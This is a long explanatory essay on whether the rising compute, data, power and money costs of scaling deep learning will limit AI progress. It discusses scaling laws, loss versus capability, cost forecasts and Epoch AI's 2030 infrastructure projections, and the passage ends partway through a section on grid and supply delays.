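# Do the costs of scaling deep learning limit machine intelligence, or only one method?

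## How the cost of training grows with performance

Deep learning is a family of methods that build AI systems out of large artificial neural networks. It underlies nearly every well-known AI system of the past decade, including the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers have improved these systems largely by scaling them up, with bigger networks, more data and more computing power for training. The improvement is regular but expensive, because each further step takes many times the resources of the one before. Researchers disagree about whether those costs will halt progress in AI. They also disagree about what a halt would mean, since a method can become too expensive even if machine intelligence has not reached a limit.

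### Training, compute and loss

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Before training, the parameters are random, so the probabilities are useless. Training repeats one procedure an enormous number of times. The network predicts the next token of some real text, and the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more probable. This procedure is called gradient descent. The first stage of training, pretraining, applies it to a very large body of collected text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a reward.

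Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on the next word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens. A probability of 25 percent gives a loss of 1.39, and raising the probability to 50 percent halves the loss to 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of four means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.37 when it has learned nothing.

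Training compute is the total arithmetic that training takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on numbers with decimals. A good estimate of the total is 6 × parameters × tokens, because for each token the network does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the adjustments. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Current runs are larger, though perhaps by less than outsiders assume. According to a Chinese-language report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, many of them far less.

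### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many trained models, most of them small and cheap, in order to predict the loss of a model too expensive to train on a guess. The standard form comes from Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues, the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

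Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no predictor could remove because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know for certain which word will follow "I really like". The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents a and b set how fast returns diminish. The coefficients A and B scale the two terms, so larger values mean that more parameters or tokens are needed to reach a given loss.

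Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. With Chinchilla's own size and data, the formula gives 1.69 for the floor, about 0.08 for limited size and about 0.16 for limited text, a total of roughly 1.94. Seven eighths of the loss was therefore already beyond reach, if the estimate of E is right, and scaling could only ever work on the remaining quarter of a point. (E deserves some suspicion. It comes from extending a fitted curve far past the data, and it changes with the text that the model has to predict.)

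In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) derive a value of one third for both exponents from generic properties of today's networks, and find that it agrees well with the Chinchilla data. If both exponents equal one third, halving the size term takes eight times the parameters and halving the text term takes eight times the tokens, because the cube root of eight is two. Compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so halving both terms takes 8 × 8 = 64 times the compute. In general, reducible loss, meaning everything above E, is proportional to compute to the power −1/6. A second halving takes another factor of 64, or 4,096 in all. These figures are sensitive to the exponents, and with Hoffmann's original values a halving takes about 90 times the compute.

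People still cite an older, more alarming estimate. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that total loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05. At that rate, halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute.

Most of the gap between 64 and a million comes from measuring reducible loss in one case and total loss in the other. Kaplan's team fitted a pure power law to the total loss, with no separate term for the irreducible part. Including that constant makes the curve look flatter than the curve for the reducible loss alone. The apparent exponent of the total loss equals the exponent of the reducible loss multiplied by the reducible share of the total. If 30 percent is reducible, an exponent of 1/6 looks like 0.05, so the two numbers can describe the same models. But Kaplan's team noted that the power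 law cannot hold indefinitely, because the loss must level off before reaching zero. For a model in Chinchilla's position, no amount of scaling could halve the total loss, because removing all the reducible loss would lower the total by only 13 percent. Halving the reducible part would lower the total from 1.94 to about 1.81.

Differences in training practice explain some of the rest. The learning-rate schedule sets how large the parameter adjustments are over the course of training. Hoffmann's team, unlike Kaplan's, adapted it to the length of each run. Bryant and Liu stress that any fit holds only for a given type of network, body of data and training recipe, since all of these choices affect the fitted constants.

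Those constants matter to the cost question because changing them is the other way to make progress. With a compute exponent of 1/6, a better method that cuts the coefficient by a tenth reaches the same loss with about 53 percent of the compute. Researchers often fold such gains into "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. The law's 64-fold increase is in effective compute. How much of that increase a developer has to supply with chips and electricity depends on how quickly methods improve.

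### What people mean by a limit

People who argue about scaling often fail to distinguish between running out of an input, reaching a cost that is no longer worth paying, and reaching an error rate that no amount of spending can reduce.

Text is the input that people most often expect to run out. Bryant and Liu write that even the largest developers are starting to reuse tokens as the supply of scraped text runs down. In the formula, the size term and the text term are equal when a developer has divided compute well between size and text and the exponents are equal. If the number of tokens then stops growing, a network of unlimited size removes the size term but leaves the text term unchanged. Infinite compute would therefore only halve the reducible loss, which 64 times as much compute would have done if text had kept growing.

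The standard formula assumes that every training token is new, so it does not cover repeated training on the same text. Bryant and Liu extend it by separating the number of unique examples from the total number seen. In their version, a fixed dataset has a best network size. Beyond that size, the lowest achievable loss gets worse even with unlimited compute, because the network memorizes the data. Their formula predicted held-out training runs better than five rival formulas in 16 of 18 tests. Liu and Gore are less concerned about running out of new text. Their theory is that the number of training steps drives the loss down, which implies that once the text is varied enough, further steps on old text may work nearly as well as steps on new text. They have not tested this implication at the scale where it would matter.

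A prohibitive price can stop scaling even when everything needed for a larger training run is available. If a run costs $100 million, then at constant prices a run with half the reducible loss costs $6.4 billion, and the next halving costs about $410 billion. At some point buyers will stop paying for larger runs. That point depends on how much the better model is worth and the price of a FLOP at the time, neither of which is a property of neural networks.

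The irreducible loss E is the lowest loss that any predictor, whatever its design or budget, can reach when predicting the next token of a particular body of text from the preceding tokens. It does not imply a matching limit on proving theorems or designing drugs, where success does not consist in predicting the next word someone else wrote.

Under a power law, returns diminish but never reach zero, because the same multiple of compute always removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. The pace of improvement therefore depends on how fast compute grows. Reducible loss halves every three years if effective compute quadruples every year, and every six years if it only doubles. The loss stops falling only if effective compute stops growing, which would require methods to stop improving and budgets to stop growing.

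### Loss is not capability

All of these figures measure the cost of prediction, but people want AI systems that can do things. A public exchange between two AI companies in late 2026 showed how much performance on the two can differ.

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, the training of a very good predictor, and that developers should therefore adopt perplexity as a common measure. They could agree on a level and not go past it until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called for agreed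 limits on how smart AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up.

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out everything the model gains from reinforcement learning. The examples are OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, a difference that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 on Anthropic's internal index, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news account of the reply. A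 cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

OpenAI's chart shows the same pattern over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi (2026) observes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which uses test-time compute, meaning computing power used on a question after training. Capability kept improving. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

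In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights and fitted their scores on Epoch's index to the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. With loss held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the overall trend for the best such models. About half of the progress in these models therefore came without any improvement in prediction, but the rest accompanied better prediction, which is a good reason not to dismiss loss altogether. Ivanov doubts whether the split carries over to the leading closed models, and it might well change if developers faced a cap on loss and put all their effort into the later stages of training.

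Loss is also easy to distort. Kaplan's second objection was that a developer could change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as strong. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite once the test text contains a Z, however capable the model is otherwise. Even honest comparisons are difficult, because developers cut text into tokens differently and train on different mixtures of data.

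The chart also suggests that a period of slow progress may not be a lasting plateau. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the end of 2025, the slow stretch would have looked like a plateau. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artifact of measurement, which Zvi doubts but does not rule out. Even if the bend is real, the chart doesn't show what it cost, because it plots loss against date. Raschka would still like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which is necessary to distinguish the effect of larger budgets from that of better methods.

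Total loss has also fallen by less than talk of halving suggests. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Total loss therefore fell by less than a quarter between the first ChatGPT and research mathematics, and reinforcement learning contributed a good part of the progress. The factor of 64 applies to halving the reducible loss, and nobody has shown that any particular ability requires a halving.

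### Four positions

People who accept this arithmetic draw different conclusions from it. Some think deep learning will need more data, power and money than is available, so its progress will stall well short of what its promoters expect. Others think chips, power supply and investment can keep growing for long enough to support many further gains in performance. Others argue that the steep growth in resources is specific to large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and that a different kind of learner could avoid it by needing far less data to reach the same skill. And some argue that certain limits, set by physics, computation or the unpredictability of the world, apply to every intelligent system, however it is built.

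## The case that rising costs will stop deep learning

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues made the best-known form of this argument in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They collected 1,058 research papers from five fields: classifying photographs, finding objects in them, answering questions about a text, picking out names in text, and translating. In every field, better results had come with steep increases in computing power. They extended the trend and concluded that progress along the same lines was fast becoming unaffordable.

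Few of the papers reported their training compute, so the team estimated it in two ways. When a paper described its network in enough detail, they counted the operations needed to pass one input through the network once. When a paper described its hardware, they multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time, and called the result the hardware burden. This measure is less precise because programs differ in how efficiently they use their chips.

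The best data came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have used since 2010 to compare image classifiers. Thompson and colleagues found that compute grew with about the ninth power of performance, measured as one divided by the error rate. Halving the error therefore took 2^9, or roughly 500, times as much compute, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 128 to about 15,000 times.

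### Expensive by design

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues argue that deep learning is costly "by design" rather than through careless engineering, because the flexibility that makes it so useful also makes it expensive. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), a magazine version of their argument, gives the example of a program that looks for cancer in X-rays. Suppose 100 details of the image determine the answer, but nobody knows which 100. Radiologists can name the details they think matter, and a small model that uses only those will learn quickly from few examples. If the radiologists have missed something, though, the model stops improving however much data it gets. A flexible model starts with everything that might matter and learns which details are relevant. With enough data and compute, it outperforms the experts' model.

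The 2020 paper measures this trade-off in a simulation in which only 10 of 1,000 possible factors matter. A model given only those 10 needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a model that used all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularization, a penalty that makes a model ignore factors that contribute little, cut the 1,500 to 175. It reduced computation much less, because the program still had to process all 1,000 factors.

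Neural networks are extremely flexible. Noisy Student, the leading image classifier when the paper came out, had 480 million parameters and only 1.2 million training images. Thompson and colleagues use this flexibility to derive a minimum for training compute. In statistical theory, the typical error of a prediction shrinks at best with the square root of the number of examples, so cutting it to a tenth takes at least 100 times the data. A network that must have more parameters than examples then needs 100 times the parameters as well. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so a tenfold improvement takes at least 10,000 times the compute. In general, compute has to grow at least with the fourth power of performance.

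The premise about parameters does not fit today's language models. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for every parameter, so its data outnumbered its parameters. But the conclusion doesn't really need the premise. Enlarging the network in step with the text is still the way to lower a language model's loss with the least compute, so compute still grows with the square of the data. With the exponents of one third that Liu and Gore derived, cutting the reducible loss by some factor multiplies the compute by the sixth power of that factor. That power lies between the theoretical minimum of four and the nine that Thompson's team observed on ImageNet. The team took some hope from the gap between four and nine, since it might mean that large algorithmic savings remained to be found.

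### The forecasts and what happened

The 2020 paper extended the fitted curves to lower error rates and estimated that training a classifier with 5 percent error on ImageNet would take 10^28 FLOP and cost about $100 billion. According to the magazine article, the error would fall to that level by 2025 if the trend of recent years continued, and training such a system would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

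Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues revised *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* in 2022, using 1,527 papers and new fits. Both versions give prices for the same targets, so the forecasts can be checked by comparing them.

| Target | 2020 version | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet), 5% error | 10^28 FLOP, $10^11 | 10^26 FLOP, $10^9 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet), 1% error | 10^37 FLOP, $10^20 | 10^33 FLOP, $10^16 |
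| Finding objects (MS COCO), 30% error | 10^32 FLOP, $10^15 | 10^23 FLOP, $10^6 |
| Answering questions (SQuAD 1.1), 2% error | 10^24 FLOP, $10^7 | 10^29 FLOP, $10^12 |
| Picking out names (CoNLL 2003), 2% error | 10^52 FLOP, $10^35 | 10^39 FLOP, $10^22 |

The forecast for finding objects failed outright. The 2020 data implied a dependence of around the 50th power, so lowering the error from 46.7 to 38.7 percent should have taken thousands of times more compute. Researchers did it in two years, and the revision puts the best system of 2022 at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of what the 2020 version gave for its predecessor. The price of a 30 percent error rate fell from a quadrillion dollars to about a million. (Question answering moved the other way, but the two versions seem to measure error differently there. The starting error is 4.6 percent in one and 9.4 percent in the other, and the field had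 not gotten worse.)

The ImageNet results fit the cost argument better. The best error rate fell from 11.5 percent in 2020 to 9.0 percent in 2022. At that pace it would reach 5 percent around 2027, about two years later than the 2021 article's trend line projected. The cost argument predicts a slowdown, but progress would also have slowed if researchers had lost interest in ImageNet.

The headline exponent for ImageNet rose from 9 to about 12.5 in the revision, so that halving the error took more than 5,000 times the compute. The projected bill for 5 percent error still fell a hundredfold, because the bills and the headline exponents come from different measures. The ninth power in the 2020 version refers to operations per pass, while the revision's formula counts every pass made during training. The projected bills match the exponents for hardware burden, which fell from about 14 to 10.8.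 With the ninth power, the 2020 projection would have been about $2 billion instead of $100 billion. The samples are also much smaller than the number of papers suggests, because so few papers report compute. The revised exponent for ImageNet depends on 80 models, and those for question answering and for picking out names depend on 12 each.

A 5 percent error rate may also not be achievable on any budget. Crowdworkers labeled the photographs, and wherever they chose the wrong category, a model that recognizes the picture correctly is marked wrong. The fitted curve has no term for these errors and falls toward zero, which makes the returns to scaling look worse than they are, as in Kaplan's early scaling law. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the errors remaining at 9 percent came from bad labels. The exponent for the other two thirds would then be about 8 instead of 12.5, and a model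 that always recognized the picture could not reach a 1 percent error rate. If more than 5 percent of the labels were wrong, it could not reach 5 percent either.

The bigger change was that developers chose to pay for general-purpose language models, which the survey had left out because it covered only tests with exact right and wrong answers. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the revised cost of reaching 5 percent error is still higher than the compute cost of most of these models, but it is no longer absurd. In the 2021 article, Thompson and colleagues discussed training one system on many kinds of data and reusing it for many tasks. They judged that the promise of this approach was "far from being realized", since image classifiers did much worse when objects appeared at unfamiliar angles. Large language models later did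 something close to it. Training remained enormously expensive, but one model could now handle translation, programming and question answering, so a price that nobody would pay for one benchmark became reasonable.

### A dispute over method

Critics made the more basic complaint that the 2020 version drew its data points from unrelated papers, whose networks, training tricks and aims differed, and ignored the controlled experiments in which researchers had enlarged a single design step by step and measured the effect precisely. The complaint was fair, since the paper does not cite Kaplan's scaling laws, which had come out earlier that year.

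The revision cites them and defends the survey. Thompson and colleagues argue that a controlled experiment covers only the designs the experimenters thought of, whereas a survey of the whole field also includes other innovations. They also distinguish scaling up from scaling down, because experimenters often take a strong design and build smaller versions of it. If the small versions are bad, the design appears to improve rapidly with compute, although the curve may only reflect how poorly the design works at small sizes. Their extreme case is a model that becomes useless if its training is one operation short, and so would appear to scale very well. One real example is NASNet, a family of image classifiers whose compute needs appeared to grow as only the 5.3rd power of improvement in performance. If that had held at larger sizes, a NASNet with the compute of one of the largest vision models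 would have had an error of 6.85 percent, more than two points better than the best existing system, but no NASNet came near that.

This is a good reason to distrust some flattering curves. It doesn't apply in the same way to Hoffmann's work, because his team extrapolated upward from small models and then trained Chinchilla to test the prediction. The authors accept that their results broadly agree with the power laws of Kaplan's team, so the disagreement is mostly about the size of the exponent. Their best evidence for their exponent is EfficientNet, another family of classifiers, which stayed close to the best available at nearly every level of compute. Its exponent was 12.3, compared with 12.2 for the field as a whole on the same measure.

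The revision also adds the year of publication to the fit, to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Three years of better methods improve results about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The fitted numbers imply that, with compute held constant, better methods would take about 14 years to halve the error on ImageNet.

### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the case from the scaling laws themselves in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He begins with a chart that OpenAI published for o1, an early reasoning model. It plots the model's accuracy on a hard mathematics test for high school students against compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the compute. Accuracy rises in a straight line, so equal gains require exponentially more compute. Computer scientists usually take this as a sign that a problem is intractable,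 or at least "intractable to the approach you are using", because it is typical of brute-force methods that try every possible solution in turn.

Ord then turns to the 2020 scaling laws, whose graphs have logarithmic scales on both axes. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows with the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters with the 13th and the data with the 11th. Computer scientists usually count polynomial growth as tractable, but the polynomials they have in mind rarely go above the third power. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before. Ord remarks that in any other part of life, people would expect a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources.

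The figure of 20 overstates the problem because it counts the irreducible loss, which no model can remove. That loss puts a ceiling on accuracy in Ord's sense, and costs rise steeply near the ceiling for any learner, however efficient. Ord also reads the Chinchilla curve's bend away from a straight line as even worse scaling than a power law, but an irreducible term produces exactly that bend. For the reducible part of the loss, the power is about six. That is still twice the highest power Ord considers normal, so much of his argument still holds.

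Ord's analogy with intractable problems has a different weakness. Computer scientists define intractability by how the work grows with the size of a problem, such as the number of cities on a salesman's route. Ord applies it to how the work grows with the quality of an answer, which has no natural unit. The percentage of test questions a model gets right depends on the mix of easy and hard questions in the test. Loss and perplexity measure the same predictions but give curves of different shapes. We have to look at what the better model can do to judge whether its gains are "modest" for the money.

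Forethought's essay contains a similar reply. Ord grants that economic value may rise much faster than measured accuracy. If it rises fast enough, each larger model earns more per dollar than the one before, and a few companies will invest as much as they can, which is roughly what has happened. A developer could keep using the revenue from each model to fund the next until it ran short of power, chips or data. It might even build systems good enough to improve AI methods, which would make the old cost curve matter less. Ord thinks scaling impressed its pioneers because they saw that costs could rise by a factor of thousands and a large company could still afford them, with an enormous prize at the end.

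Ord's essay also assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor, which he put at about three a year when he wrote it, and leave the exponent unchanged. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes algorithms whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In an example with invented numbers, mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token, might save a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Such an improvement changes the exponent. With Davidson's numbers, halving the reducible loss would take about 42 times as much compute instead of 64 times. The curve would still be steep, and measurements from the developers would be needed to know how large the effect is.

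Falling costs can also matter a great deal even if the exponent does not change. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of performance, measured on five tests of mathematics, science and games, has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This is the price of abilities that some model already has, and reaching the next level first can still be very expensive.

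### The AI100 panel

In November 2026, a prominent panel supported the view that scaling is running into limits. The panel was convened by the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of 12. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists as the panel's first main conclusion that scaling produced the chief advances of the past five years but now faces constraints on data and compute, which moves the frontier toward reasoning and test-time compute. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel found that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for the leading models is too expensive. The panel expects developers to turn next to better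 algorithms and smaller models, and to let models reason for longer.

Whether scaling costs too much also depends on its value, and on this the panel disagrees with Ord's optimistic reply. Constantin quotes the panel's verdict that "AI is not yet paying its way", since the economic effects do not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. If that continues, investors will eventually stop financing larger runs, whatever the models can do. But the lack of returns so far is weak evidence that they will never come, particularly for a technology whose abilities change from year to year.

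Reasoning also avoids the rising costs of scaling less completely than the panel's forecast might suggest. The o1 chart that Ord criticizes uses a logarithmic axis for test-time compute too, so extra thinking also has diminishing returns. And METR reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the company's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in the years before. That would be unexpected if pretraining had little room left to improve, although the panel could still be right if the improvement was very expensive.

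The project's history is a reason for caution. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announces a talk by Wooldridge that revisits the 2021 panel's predictions and considers why insiders underestimated how far scaling would go. The new panel seems aware that it could make the same mistake. According to Smith, it concludes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

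### A change of method

Thompson and colleagues use their cost projections to show how large an efficiency gain the field needs, and did not expect anyone to pay the projected costs. For instance, reaching 5 percent error on ImageNet for what 9 percent error cost in 2022 would require a 567-fold gain in efficiency. They considered possible sources of such gains and found none sufficient. Specialized chips were yielding diminishing returns. Pruning, which removes unimportant connections from a trained network, makes the network cheaper to use but does little to reduce the cost of training it. So they expected either a breakthrough in efficiency or a turn toward methods that build in more expert knowledge, and in the 2021 article they warned of "much slower progress" if neither came.

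Ord infers from the same inefficiency that better approaches probably exist, and he takes the human mind as proof that they are possible. Whoever finds one could run it in the large data centers that developers built for the less efficient method, and capability could jump within a short time. On this view, the money that companies now spend on scaling makes an eventual change of method more abrupt.

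## The case that chips, power and money can keep growing

A steep cost curve halts progress only when developers cannot get, or will not pay for, the next multiple of computing power. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which in turn used about 10,000 times as much as the rudimentary GPT-2 of 2019. With a compute exponent of 1/6, another increase of that size would cut the reducible loss to about a fifth of its previous level, even without better methods.

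The largest training runs had reached about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and were growing fourfold a year, a pace that would lead to the same 2 × 10^29 FLOP after six more years. Epoch was therefore saying that the supply of inputs could sustain the trend until 2030. It mostly did not address whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### Four ceilings

Epoch calculated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030 if it were the only one.

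| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. With its share of cooling and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,700 watts, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch to less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

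Epoch expected US data centers to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 60 going to other uses and 30 to AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the AI share and put 80 percent of that into one run, the run would have 8 gigawatts. It would need 6, which leaves a thin margin for a six-year forecast (the full range was 2 to 45), and Epoch judged that power would probably be the first limit reached.

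No single site was likely to supply that much, so the run would have to be spread over several. The distance between them would matter little. Even data centers on an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber could synchronize in 110 milliseconds, which allows 240 million parameter updates in 300 days. That is enough for a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, provided the connections can carry enough data.

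High-bandwidth memory and the packaging step that joins it to the processor limited the supply of AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's processors, had plenty of capacity for the silicon itself. Epoch projected that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year as memory and packaging capacity expanded. In its middle case, one developer could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to training, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP, while the on-trend run needed about 20 million.

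The estimate for data had the widest range because Epoch counted pictures and video as well as text. Text from the indexed web alone would have supported about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half the forecast.

### The latency limit

Money can buy more power and more chips, but it does much less to reduce delays in training. A network has to finish one batch of text before it starts the next, because each batch changes the parameters. Within a batch, the data passes through the network's layers in order, once forward to make predictions and once backward to work out the adjustments. Extra chips let a developer put more text into each batch, but each layer still has to wait for the previous one to finish.

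Each layer performs four matrix multiplications in a row, so the two passes require eight. On the hardware Epoch examined, a multiplication took at least 4.5 microseconds however small it was, and sharing the result among the eight chips of a server took another 9.2 microseconds. At 13.7 microseconds each, the eight multiplications take about 110 microseconds per layer per batch.

To find the largest possible run, Epoch assumed a delay of 120 microseconds per layer, batches of 60 million tokens, and 20 tokens of text per parameter, as in Chinchilla. It also assumed that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. Under those assumptions, the largest network that could finish training in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and train on 14 quadrillion tokens in about 233 million batches. That leaves a tenth of a second per batch, enough for roughly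 850 layers. The run would take about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

A network of that size would have to be spread over many servers, and messages between servers are slower. In Epoch's example with 300 million H100s, the delay rises to 400 microseconds per layer and the ceiling falls to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Halving every delay would raise the ceiling by a factor of only 2.8, because the number of sequential steps grows with the 4/3 power of the number of parameters, while compute grows with the square.

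Larger batches would help more, but beyond a critical size, extra text in a batch adds little. Epoch's final range of 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 rests on a conjecture that this critical size grows with model size. Even the low end is 15 times the 2030 forecast, so the latency limit matters mainly in the decade after 2030. Developers might raise the limit by using fewer layers or by connecting servers more directly.

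### The forecast against what companies have built

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extended the trends again. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would take 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A thousand times that is about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, somewhat above the 2024 forecast.

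One difficulty with Epoch AI's 2025 projection is that the largest training runs would use a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch expected the total capacity of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year and the largest runs to grow four- to fivefold. It argued that runs had room to grow faster because a single run used only about 2.5 percent of the total. But over five years the total would grow about 64-fold and the largest run 1,000-fold, so the run of 2030 would use nearly 40 percent of the world's AI chips. Longer runs would ease this only for a while. Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times, and expects runs to approach a practical maximum of about nine months around 2027.

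Chip supply has so far grown a little faster than the report assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 780 million by the end of 2029. A quarter of that would be nearly twice what the 2024 middle case allowed for one developer.

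Data centers are also ahead of schedule. The 2024 forecast expected single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. The largest in operation is now a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 1,037 megawatts for the computing equipment alone, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis follows with 946 megawatts. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. (These are estimates from satellite images and permits, and Epoch expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.)

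Training runs have fallen behind the 2024 trend, which implied a run of about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. No known run has used more compute than Grok 4. Hardware does not explain the shortfall, because Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. At 40 percent of its peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, it could complete a run of nearly 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, 15 times the compute of Grok 4.

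Developers have found other uses for their chips. Each GPT model took roughly 100 times the compute of the one before until GPT-5 broke the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Continuing the pattern would have taken 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone, soon after many people had found the very large GPT-4.5 disappointing. Serving customers also takes chips that could be used for training, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Developers now disclose little, so some secret run may well be larger than Grok 4's, but the public record fits better with developers choosing not to build the largest possible model than with their being unable to.

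### Grid queues, memory and local votes

The usual objection to such forecasts is that factories and power lines take longer to build than the trends suggest. Epoch considered these delays in its 2024 analysis. New transmission lines in the United States typically took about ten years, new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and large transformers took up to two years to arrive.

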